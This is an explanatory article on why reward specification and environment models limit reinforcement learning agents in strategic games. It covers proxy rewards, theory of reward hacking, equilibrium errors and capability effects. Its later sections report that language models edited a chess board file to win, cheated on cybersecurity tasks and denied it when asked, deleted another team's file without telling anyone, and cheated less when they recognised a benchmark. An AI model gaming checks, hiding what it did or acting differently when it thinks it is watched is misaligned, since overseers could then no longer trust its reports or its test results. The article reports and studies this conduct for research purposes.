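# Reward specification and environment modelling as the bottleneck for reinforcement learning agents in strategic settings

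## What a reinforcement learning agent is given, and what makes a setting strategic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical score as it goes, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total. The method has produced programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and researchers now use it to train agents that defend computer networks or play military wargames. These settings are strategic because other agents act in the same environment, and what works best for each depends on what the others do.

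A reinforcement learning agent's specification consists of the rules for what earns a score and the world in which the agent practises. Somebody has to create both before learning can start. A recurring claim is that, in strategic settings, specification limits what agents achieve more than learning algorithms or computing power do. Judging that claim requires some terms from reinforcement learning and from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on several parties.

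### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent acts, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes; game theorists call the same thing a strategy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

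$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for less the further off it is. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and this sum serves as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. At γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between the two fields, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A corridor has three cells, L, M and R. The agent can step left or right; a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R pays 1 and ends the matter, everything else pays 0, and γ is 0.9. The value of standing in M and heading right is then

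$$V(M) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V(M), \quad \text{so} \quad V(M) = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976.$$

The same calculation one cell further back gives V(L) ≈ 0.857, and the best policy is to go right everywhere.

Suppose a faulty sensor adds a reward of 0.1 for every step on which the agent, standing in L, pushes left against the end wall. Pushing forever earns a total discounted reward of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, more than the 0.857 from walking to R, so the best policy from L is to push the wall. With γ = 0.5, the effective horizon shrinks to 2 steps. Pushing then earns only 0.2 and walking about 0.395, so the agent walks. The fault changes the best policy only when the agent looks far enough ahead for the small rewards to add up, and a stronger learning algorithm would just find that policy sooner.

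An agent can also learn the wrong policy when the reward is correct but the model of the corridor is not. Suppose pushing the wall gives a reward of 0.088 a step, or 0.88 in total. In the real corridor, where one step in five fails, pushing the wall is worth more than walking. In a simulator with the same reward rule but no failed steps, walking is worth 0.9, so an agent trained there would learn to walk, which is the wrong policy for the real corridor.

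### How the agent finds out what its task is

In the corridor, only the reward for entering R marks it as the destination. According to the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent initially knows only which states and actions are possible, and must discover the transition rule and the reward function by acting. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of training environments, calls the reward function the "sole target-driven signal" in reinforcement learning. In the corridor, however, changing the discount factor or the slipping altered the best policy while the reward function stayed the same. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with language models, therefore overstates the role of reward when it concludes that the choice of reward entirely determines the behavior an agent learns. It is safer to say that the agent learns about its task from the reward function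 and the environment, and has no third source to check them against.

The designers do have a third source, namely what they wanted in the first place. *MLREF* sets this out formally as a reward design problem. The designer picks a reward function $R$ from a set of candidates, a learning algorithm turns it into a policy $\pi_R$, and a separate fitness function $F$ judges how well that policy performs the task. The best reward function is the one whose policy scores highest on $F$:

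$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(\pi_R).$$

The agent trains on $R$ alone, while $F$ represents the designers' intended objective. Often that objective is too rare, too resource-intensive or too vague to score at every step, so $R$ is a proxy reward used in its place. For a hospital's network, the intended objective might be that patients get treated and their records stay private, while the proxy subtracts a point for each infected computer. The formula also shows why reward design is slow, since testing a candidate reward properly means training an agent on it. It assumes that $F$ can be computed, but in many of the settings below $F$ can only be approximated.

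People use the word "environment" in different ways. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed people in the industry that builds training environments. They note that the term traditionally covers the transition rule, the reward function and the starting states. Rewards and transition rules go wrong in different ways, so it helps to separate them. The environment model is the set of rules by which actions lead to new states, whether programmers wrote it by hand as a simulator or a learning system inferred it from data.

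### Adding other agents

A stochastic game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Garrido-Merchán compares the two definitions and shows that they differ in only two ways. In a stochastic game, the next state depends on the actions of all the agents, and each agent has its own reward function. If the game has only one state and one step, the rewards reduce to a table of payoffs.

Take two shops that sell the same product. Each can hold its price or cut it, and each cell gives Shop 1's payoff first.

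| | Shop 2 holds | Shop 2 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Shop 1 cuts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. If Shop 2 holds, Shop 1 earns 3 by holding and 5 by cutting. If Shop 2 cuts, Shop 1 earns 0 by holding and 1 by cutting. Cutting is therefore Shop 1's best response in both cases, and likewise for Shop 2. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The only one here is for both shops to cut, which earns them 1 each. Both would prefer that they both hold and earn 3 each, but then either could gain 2 by cutting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example of a general-sum game, in which the agents' payoffs need not offset each other.

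In a zero-sum game one side gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a defender can guard one of two servers while an attacker strikes one of them, with the defender's payoff first:

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Defender guards B | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Here the best response depends entirely on what the opponent does. Against an attacker who strikes A 70% of the time, the defender does best by always guarding A, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An attacker who notices will switch to B, and the defender's average will fall to −1. In every cell of the table, one side would do better by switching, so no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random with equal odds. The defender then averages 0, and the attacker cannot lower that.

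Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself, so that the opponent improves along with the learner. It suits two-player zero-sum games because the environment needs to produce only one reward, which it can negate for the other side. Self-play can still fail in these games. If both sides in the server game always switch to their current best response, they cycle through the four cells for as long as training lasts, a pattern Garrido-Merchán describes for learners that cannot randomise. A learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process while the other agents' policies are fixed, but its environment changes during training if they learn too.

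Whether to model a game as zero-sum or general-sum is thus a design decision with large effects. Garrido-Merchán calls the choice of reward structure "the single most consequential line in an environment specification", and classes every market and every system whose agents have separate owners as general-sum. In network defence, a zero-sum payoff like the server game's is an approximation, because a ransomware gang's takings rarely equal its victim's losses.

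### Rules that come with the game, and rules that designers invent

Designers have to do almost none of this work for chess and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and was given only the rules. Under those rules, each game of self-play ended with a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. That score is the intended objective, so AlphaZero needed no proxy. The environment model was also exact, because the game engine could compute the next position from any position and legal move (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Practice and match games followed the same rules. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against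 it.

The same learning procedure also mastered shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, though with a separate training run for each game. Each resulting policy was tied to the rules under which it had trained, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game cannot play another well.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, a later DeepMind program that matched AlphaZero's strength without receiving the rules. MuZero learned its own model of how positions lead to rewards and good moves, and used it to search ahead. But it still needed a real environment to practise in, which returned the true next position after each move and the true result at the end of each game. An environment that accurate is hard to come by for network attacks or international crises.

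Network defence shows how much designers have to make up. Unlike chess, it does not fit a Markov decision process naturally, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, observe. Real attackers do not wait their turn, the defender sees only part of the network, and there is never a state in which the defender has definitively won. Somebody therefore has to invent a score. The documentation of one simulator, C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function*, defines it as a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties:

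$$R(o,a) = \sum_j w^B_j B_j(o,a) - \sum_k w^P_k P_k(o,a),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $a$ is its action. A bonus might reward taking over a machine or collecting data, and a penalty might punish running into a firewall. (The agent in this case is the attacker.) Every weight is somebody's judgement about how much one event matters compared with another. Bates and colleagues tested several rewards for the same defensive task. One pays +1 whenever no machine is compromised, another subtracts 1 for each compromised machine, and a third does that and charges for defensive actions as well. All three are reasonable readings of "keep the attacker out", but only the third sets an exchange rate between a lost machine and the effort of restoring it.

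Designers also invent the simulated world. In *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition in network defence, entrants protect a drone base station belonging to Florin, a fictional nation under cyber-attack from its fictional neighbour Guilder. Smaller design decisions can matter more than this story. The simulators in this field divide time into steps and fix the order in which the two sides move. Bates and colleagues found that an attacker could seize a machine and the defender could restore it within a single step, so that neither the observation nor the reward showed any breach. They introduced a separate score that takes the larger of two counts, machines compromised during the step and machines compromised at its end. In their illustration, the score is 3 where the end-of-step count is 2. This score is closer to the intended objective than the training reward is, but a count of compromised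 machines is still a proxy for the harm an attack would cause.

Some flaws are plain programming errors. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) examined the widely used simulator behind an earlier round of the same competition and found defensive actions that did not work as intended, a penalty that only certain kinds of break-in triggered reliably, and observations that missed some attacks. Because the company network is imaginary, the simulator can be checked only against what its designers meant to build, and not against an established set of rules like those of chess.

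Markets fall in between. A firm's accounts record its profit, so the designers of a trading agent start with a usable reward, though they still have to choose the period over which to count profit and how much risk to accept. Modelling the other traders is harder, because a record of past prices doesn't show how they would have reacted to orders the agent never placed.

Crisis planning offers even less to start from, because the outcomes that matter are rare and nobody can rerun them. *MiniHedgemony*, a student project at Stanford by Wang and Soatto, adapts the wargame Hedgemony into a training environment. The research organisation RAND developed Hedgemony to help defence planners decide how to spend limited resources. The adapted version has two players with different roles, 20 turns and simultaneous moves, and each agent receives 23 numbers describing its situation. It is meant to reproduce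 only part of RAND's game, which was itself a simplification of real defence planning. The basic reward follows the game's scoring rules, which are also someone's opinion about what counts as strategic success. Even if an agent becomes very good at MiniHedgemony, we may still not know how it would perform in an actual crisis.

### Two forms of the bottleneck claim

The claim that specification is the bottleneck can take a weak or a strong form. In the weak form, a good specification is necessary, because no algorithm or amount of computing power will produce the behaviour the designers want if the reward or the environment model is badly wrong. In the strong form, specification limits performance more than algorithms or computing power do, so effort spent on better rewards and environments would improve performance more than the same effort spent on either of the others.

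The corridor example already illustrates the weak form of the claim, which few researchers would dispute. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point, calling reward design an important challenge "alongside the capability of the learning algorithm itself".

The strong form of the bottleneck claim does not hold in chess. Stockfish and AlphaZero played under the same exact rules and win condition, so specification cannot explain why one beat the other. They differed in algorithm and hardware. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. When the specification is already given, something else must be the limit. The strong form is therefore best read as a claim about settings where designers have to invent the payoffs, the rules or both.

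Barber and Denain come close to this claim for agents built on language models. They call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities", and argue that without good ones, extra computing power may be wasted. That argument supports the weak form better than the strong, since an input can be indispensable without being the scarcest. They also report that AI companies still spend far more on computing power than on environments. This doesn't settle the question either, because total spending on an input is little evidence of how much additional spending would help.

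"Specification" covers several things, and which one holds an agent back depends on the task. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search that could redesign an agent's reward, its observations or both. On a grid-world puzzle of medium difficulty, redesigning only the reward gave 2% success, while redesigning only the observations gave 99%. On a tracking task for a robot arm, redesigning only the observations failed completely, while redesigning only the reward gave 71%. These results compare two parts of the specification, on tasks without opponents. Testing the strong form of the claim in a strategic setting would mean improving the specification while holding the algorithm and computing power fixed, then doing the reverse, and judging both sets of agents on the intended objective instead of the reward they trained on.

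## How a wrong payoff becomes a wrong strategy

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and driving the wrong way, and it did not finish the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

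This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which the agent scores well on the specified reward but fails the intended objective. The lagoon works like the end wall in the corridor example, because a small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly outweighs the reward for reaching a destination. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the scoring rule only partly explains the behaviour. With no lagoon on the course, or with the targets placed differently, the boat would probably not have learned to go in circles under the same rule.

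Researchers rewarded agents in the combat game StarCraft II for damage to enemy units, counting both health and shields. The units of one race regenerate their shields, so the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. The goal of the battle was to destroy the enemy, but doing so would have ended the reward.

### Two rewards that rank policies in opposite order

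Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the reward the designers really care about, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its return under the reward they wrote down. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

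$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

During training, an agent may move from a policy $\pi$ to a policy $\pi'$ that earns more proxy reward but does the intended job worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can't make the agent do its job worse. Whether such a pair exists depends on the environment and on which policies the agent can adopt.

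Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning both other rooms (0 points), while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe. It gives equal scores to some results that the owner ranks differently, but it never scores a worse result above a better one. Rounding can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each causes no reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5 to the owner) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

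These conclusions assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, which gives it eight possible policies. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe for those eight, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom nine times in ten, earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner. The first policy therefore gets a higher proxy reward even though it is worse for the owner.

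Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means, roughly, some policy along with every policy that slightly changes its probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason lies in how returns add up. A policy's expected return is

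$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is therefore linear in these visit counts, and each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. When two reward functions rise in different directions, some small step goes uphill on one and downhill on the other. An open set always leaves room for that step. Looking only at good policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within some small margin of the best also contains an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general theorem that covers errors in the environment model as well as in the reward.

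The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that any true reward then has at least one proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, and that never reverses its ranking of two policies. If the true reward is gradually changed into its exact opposite, every strict preference must reverse by the end, and each must become a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie therefore loses a distinction that the true reward makes, but reverses none of its preferences.

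*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies and repairs a small gap in this argument. The first tie must leave some policies untied, but if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, every policy ties at once. With two policies, for example, the only possibility between full agreement and full reversal is a reward that is indifferent between them. The original theorem required only that two policies have different visit counts. The corrected version also requires that the visit counts not be collinear, which is true of most realistic sets of policies.

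The finite case is of limited use to designers. The proof constructs its safe proxy from the true reward, which designers have been unable to write down. Strategic settings also often require randomising, as in the server game, where any predictable defence loses. If an agent can choose its probabilities freely, its policy set is one on which hackability is unavoidable.

But hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts reversals that may never come up in training and treats tiny reversals like disastrous ones. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives a small example in which a reversal does come up in training. A robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor counts the squares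 that don't look dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on dirt disposed of, while one that took it to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. An agent trained on the sensor reading, with some guidance towards the dirt and the bin, ended with a sensor score of 23 and no dirt in the bin.

Osei then penalized the agent for covering dirt and for still holding it at the end. In this small environment, those penalties exactly equal the gap between the proxy and true rewards. The new agent stopped hiding dirt and disposed of two of the four pieces. It also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalties may not fully explain the improvement. Designing them also required knowing in advance every way the agent could exploit the proxy reward.

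### Proxies that hold up only in ordinary play

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to how people choose proxies in practice. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the way people currently do the task. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy $\pi$ that does worse than the reference:

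$$\text{corr}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(R_{\text{proxy}}, R_{\text{true}}) > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This explains why a sensible person would pick the CoastRunners score. When people are trying to win the race, hitting targets plausibly goes with making progress, except in a lagoon where they have no reason to stay. The definition also excludes harmless reversals. Its weakness is that what counts as hacking depends on the reference. The circling boat clearly fails compared with human racers, but it might not count as hacking compared with a boat steered at random, which would also be unlikely to finish.

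The same pattern appeared in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, whose organisers knew that their measure was imperfect. NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must descend about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, which is called ascension. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports that the organisers ranked entries first by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No entry ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. In-game score is a reasonable guide in human play, where winning runs average 6.98 million points, although some experts try to win with as few points as possible.

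The entrants adapted to the score. Some programs deliberately stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but probably contributed to many deaths from starvation. Others ended a game once they had enough points. The winning program had a median score of 5,300, just above what the game's community considers a beginner's score. The three best programs were hand-coded, so part of the gaming came from human programmers, who responded to the incentive much as a learning algorithm would. Dharna and colleagues nonetheless describe the entries as agents that "learned" to camp near the surface and kill monsters.

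The contest is only partial evidence that specification is the bottleneck. Ascension was the right objective and the organisers put it first, but it was too rare to separate the entries. Under the same scoring rules, the best hand-coded program had nearly three times the median score of the best entry that used a neural network. Hambro and colleagues attribute the gap partly to unsolved problems in learning, such as working out which early action led to a much later result. Better scoring rules might have discouraged camping without bringing any of these programs close to winning.

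### A wrong payoff in a guarding game

In the examples so far, the agent exploits the faulty reward. In a strategic setting, an opponent can exploit it too. Suppose a defender can guard one of two sites and an attacker strikes one of them. An attacker who is not caught gains 3 at site A or 1 at site B, and a caught attacker gains nothing. The table gives the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss.

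| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 3 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the defender guards A. Striking A then earns the attacker $3(1-p)$ on average, and striking B earns $p$. If one of these is larger, the attacker picks it, so the defender does best by making them equal:

$$3(1-p) = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 3/4.$$

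The defender guards A three-quarters of the time and loses 0.75 on average, whichever site the attacker chooses.

Suppose the designers value both sites at 1, perhaps because their reward subtracts one point per site lost. The equation becomes $1-p = p$, and the trained defender guards each site half the time. This defence is optimal under the written payoffs, since no attacker can expect to gain more than 0.5. But an attacker who knows what A is worth will strike A every time and gain 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average, twice the loss under the right defence.

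This is a reversal in Skalse and colleagues' sense, provided that each defence faces the attacker who does best against it. Guarding each site half the time loses less than guarding A three-quarters of the time under the written payoffs (0.5 against 0.75), but more under the true payoffs (1.5 against 0.75). Against a fixed attacker who picks a site by coin toss, every defence loses 0.5 under the written payoffs. Practice against such an attacker would therefore give the defender no reason to favour A, even though an attack there does more damage.

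The same calculation works for any written values. If A's value is $r$ times the other value, the defender guards A with probability $r/(r+1)$. Doubling both values doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on their ratio.

| Written value of A relative to B | Probability of guarding A | True loss if attacker strikes A | True loss if attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
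| 3 to 1 (correct) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Undervaluing A by a factor of three adds 0.75 to the loss, while overvaluing it by the same factor adds only 0.15. Designers who are unsure what the important site is worth would do better here to guess high. They can't tell from the simulator's score which mistake they have made, because the defence in each row is optimal for the payoffs as written.

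### How far a small error can move an equilibrium

Designers rarely know payoffs exactly, so it would help to know how much a small error can cost. Suppose that every written payoff, for every agent and every combination of actions, is within ε of the true one. Call agent $i$'s true expected payoff $u_i$ and its written one $\hat{u}_i$. An expected payoff is an average of entries in the table, so these two also differ by at most ε. Let σ be an equilibrium of the written game, and let σ′ be the same set of policies except that agent $i$ has switched to another. Then

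$$u_i(\sigma') \le \hat{u}_i(\sigma') + \varepsilon \le \hat{u}_i(\sigma) + \varepsilon \le u_i(\sigma) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps each use the error bound once, and the middle step holds because no agent can gain by changing only its own policy at an equilibrium of the written game. In the true game, an agent can therefore gain at most 2ε from such a change, so the policies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

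This guarantee is loose in the guarding game. Valuing both sites at 1 makes the largest error 2, so the bound is 4, which is more than anyone can win. Valuing both at 2 gives the same half-and-half policies but reduces the largest error to 1 and the bound to 2. Under these policies, each side could actually gain only 0.5 by changing its strategy. The attacker averages 1 and could get 1.5 by always striking A, while the defender could cut its average loss from 1 to 0.5 by always guarding A.

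The bound is weaker in games with many steps. An error of up to ε at every step can accumulate to ε/(1−γ) over the effective horizon, so the possible gain from switching rises to 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a gain of up to 2.

In two-player zero-sum games, the same reasoning also limits the damage a clever opponent can do. Changing every payoff by at most ε changes the worst-case loss of any defence by at most ε. The defence that is best under the wrong payoffs therefore has a worst-case loss at most 2ε greater than that of the truly best defence, even if the two defences are very different.

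This protection does not extend to general-sum games. In the earlier example, the two shops each earn 3 if both hold their prices. If a shop that cuts its price while the other holds earns 3.1 instead of 5, cutting is still each shop's best response whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cut. But if the designer writes 2.9 instead of 3.1, an error of 0.2, neither shop gains by undercutting a rival that holds, so both holding also becomes an equilibrium.

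In the true game, when both shops are holding their prices, one gains only 0.1 by cutting, which is within the bound of 2ε, or 0.4. But once one shop cuts, the other earns nothing until it cuts too, and they end up with 1 each instead of 3. The bound limits only what one agent gains by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, not how far the policies are from a true equilibrium or how much everyone loses as the agents respond to one another.

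### Goals that no reward function captures

In the examples so far, a correct reward existed and the designers missed it, but some goals have no correct reward. This is true at least in the standard frame, where the reward depends on the current state and action and the agent maximises the expected total. Skalse and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent starts in room 0 or room 1 with equal probability and at each step chooses which room to be in next, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. It has four deterministic policies: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, stay put, or switch rooms every time. These policies can be ranked in 24 ways, and they found that reward functions can produce only 12 of those rankings.

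A simple goal falls among the missing orders. Suppose that a colleague needs to know where to find the agent without knowing where it started. Either room will do, so "always 0" and "always 1" should both rank above "stay" and "switch". Adding up the discounted rewards shows that, whatever numbers the designers choose,

$$J(\text{always 0}) + J(\text{always 1}) = 1.5\, J(\text{stay}) + 0.5\, J(\text{switch}).$$

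The average value of the two good policies is thus always a weighted average of the values of the two bad ones, so the good policies can't both be better than both bad ones. Designers can reward the agent for going to room 0, but then they are making a choice that the goal left open. Abel and colleagues (2021) made the general point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards of this kind cannot express every ordering of policies, or of the histories that policies produce.

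Some forms of risk aversion fail for the same reason. A trading firm might judge a strategy by its average profit minus twice the variance. Guaranteed profits of 4 and 6 then score 4 and 6. A coin toss between them has an average of 5 and a variance of 1, so it scores 3, less than either. No reward assigned to the outcomes can reproduce that ranking, because the expected reward of the coin toss is always halfway between the rewards of its two outcomes. The firm could penalise variance outside the reward function, by changing what the learning algorithm maximises.

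A reward function can express some kinds of caution. A firm that values each extra pound less than the one before can set the reward to the square root of its final profit, as long as the agent's state includes the running total. Skalse and colleagues note that for any one desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. This helps little in a strategic setting, where designers train an agent because they don't know what the best behaviour is.

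### Whether abler agents hack more

A wrong reward might do little harm if the agent is too weak to find the reward's flaws. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four environments: traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar management and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote faulty rewards for each and varied the agents' abilities by changing the size of their neural networks, how finely they could control their actions, and the amount of noise in their observations. More capable agents typically scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

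In some cases, once the agent passed a certain level of ability, it abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, larger networks learned to keep cars from joining a motorway so that those already on it could go fast. Pan and colleagues called such jumps phase transitions and warned that they make systems hard to monitor, because tests on a weaker agent do not show that a jump is coming. However, Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in only five of the nine settings.

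Those agents had only the reward to guide them. Language models start with broad knowledge of what people want, which could make them less likely to exploit a faulty score. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested trained models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a customer-service agent could send the rating link only to friendly customers. In another, a programming task included a test with a wrong expected answer, so only incorrect code could pass. Every model gamed the score at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and Anthropic's Claude models least.

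To isolate the effect of training, one study compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had used reinforcement learning to improve the first model's reasoning, producing the second. The second model gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. Gaming rose by an average of 301% on programming tasks, which resemble much of what such models train on, and by 43% on other tasks. Greater skill explains part of the increase, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

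Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. Telling models not to exploit the flaw, or giving them a way to withdraw from the task, reduced gaming a lot but did not eliminate it.

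A wrong payoff can lead to a wrong strategy even in chess, whose rules are exact. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they had no hope of beating fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs.

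AlphaZero could not have done this, because legal moves were its only actions. The language models could also edit files, so the rules of chess described only part of their environment. The specification failed anyone who wanted to find out how well the models play chess, because the results didn't measure that. Whether the models misbehaved is less clear, since an instruction to win doesn't forbid editing a file, and a programmer testing the software might have done the same.

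Similar behaviour was still common in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five leading models had cheated on cybersecurity tasks it gave them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, noted that most of the models would not admit it when asked. The institute added that the models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning either, so reading that reasoning is not enough to catch it.

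By December, some developers' agents were cheating less. The security company Gray Swan began publishing results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, though Gray Swan reports only 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1%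 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

These figures are consistent with the UK finding that every model cheated at least sometimes. But they are evidence against a simple rule that more capable agents hack more, because some of the strongest models available had the lowest rates. An agent's ability determines which flaws it can find, while its training also affects whether it uses them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention that developers repair environments and rewards as they discover new hacks, and write detailed scoring guides for the programs that judge answers. If that work explains the low rates, it supports the view that specification matters, but Gray Swan's comparison can't separate its effect from those of other differences between companies.

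Low rates may also be partly due to models noticing that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, whose rate in Gray Swan's test was also 4.1%. The newest models do seem to cheat less than their predecessors, but how much less depends heavily on the test, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a benchmark will look safer there than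 it is in use.

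## Intermediate rewards and how they change play

Payoffs can differ from the intended objective by mistake, but designers also change them on purpose. In a long game the objective is usually to win, and an untrained agent wins too rarely to learn from its wins. If a win takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, an agent choosing at random wins about once in a million attempts. Every failure scores the same, so the agent can't tell a good start from a bad one. When the agent does win, it still has to work out which of its actions led to the win, which is called the credit assignment problem.

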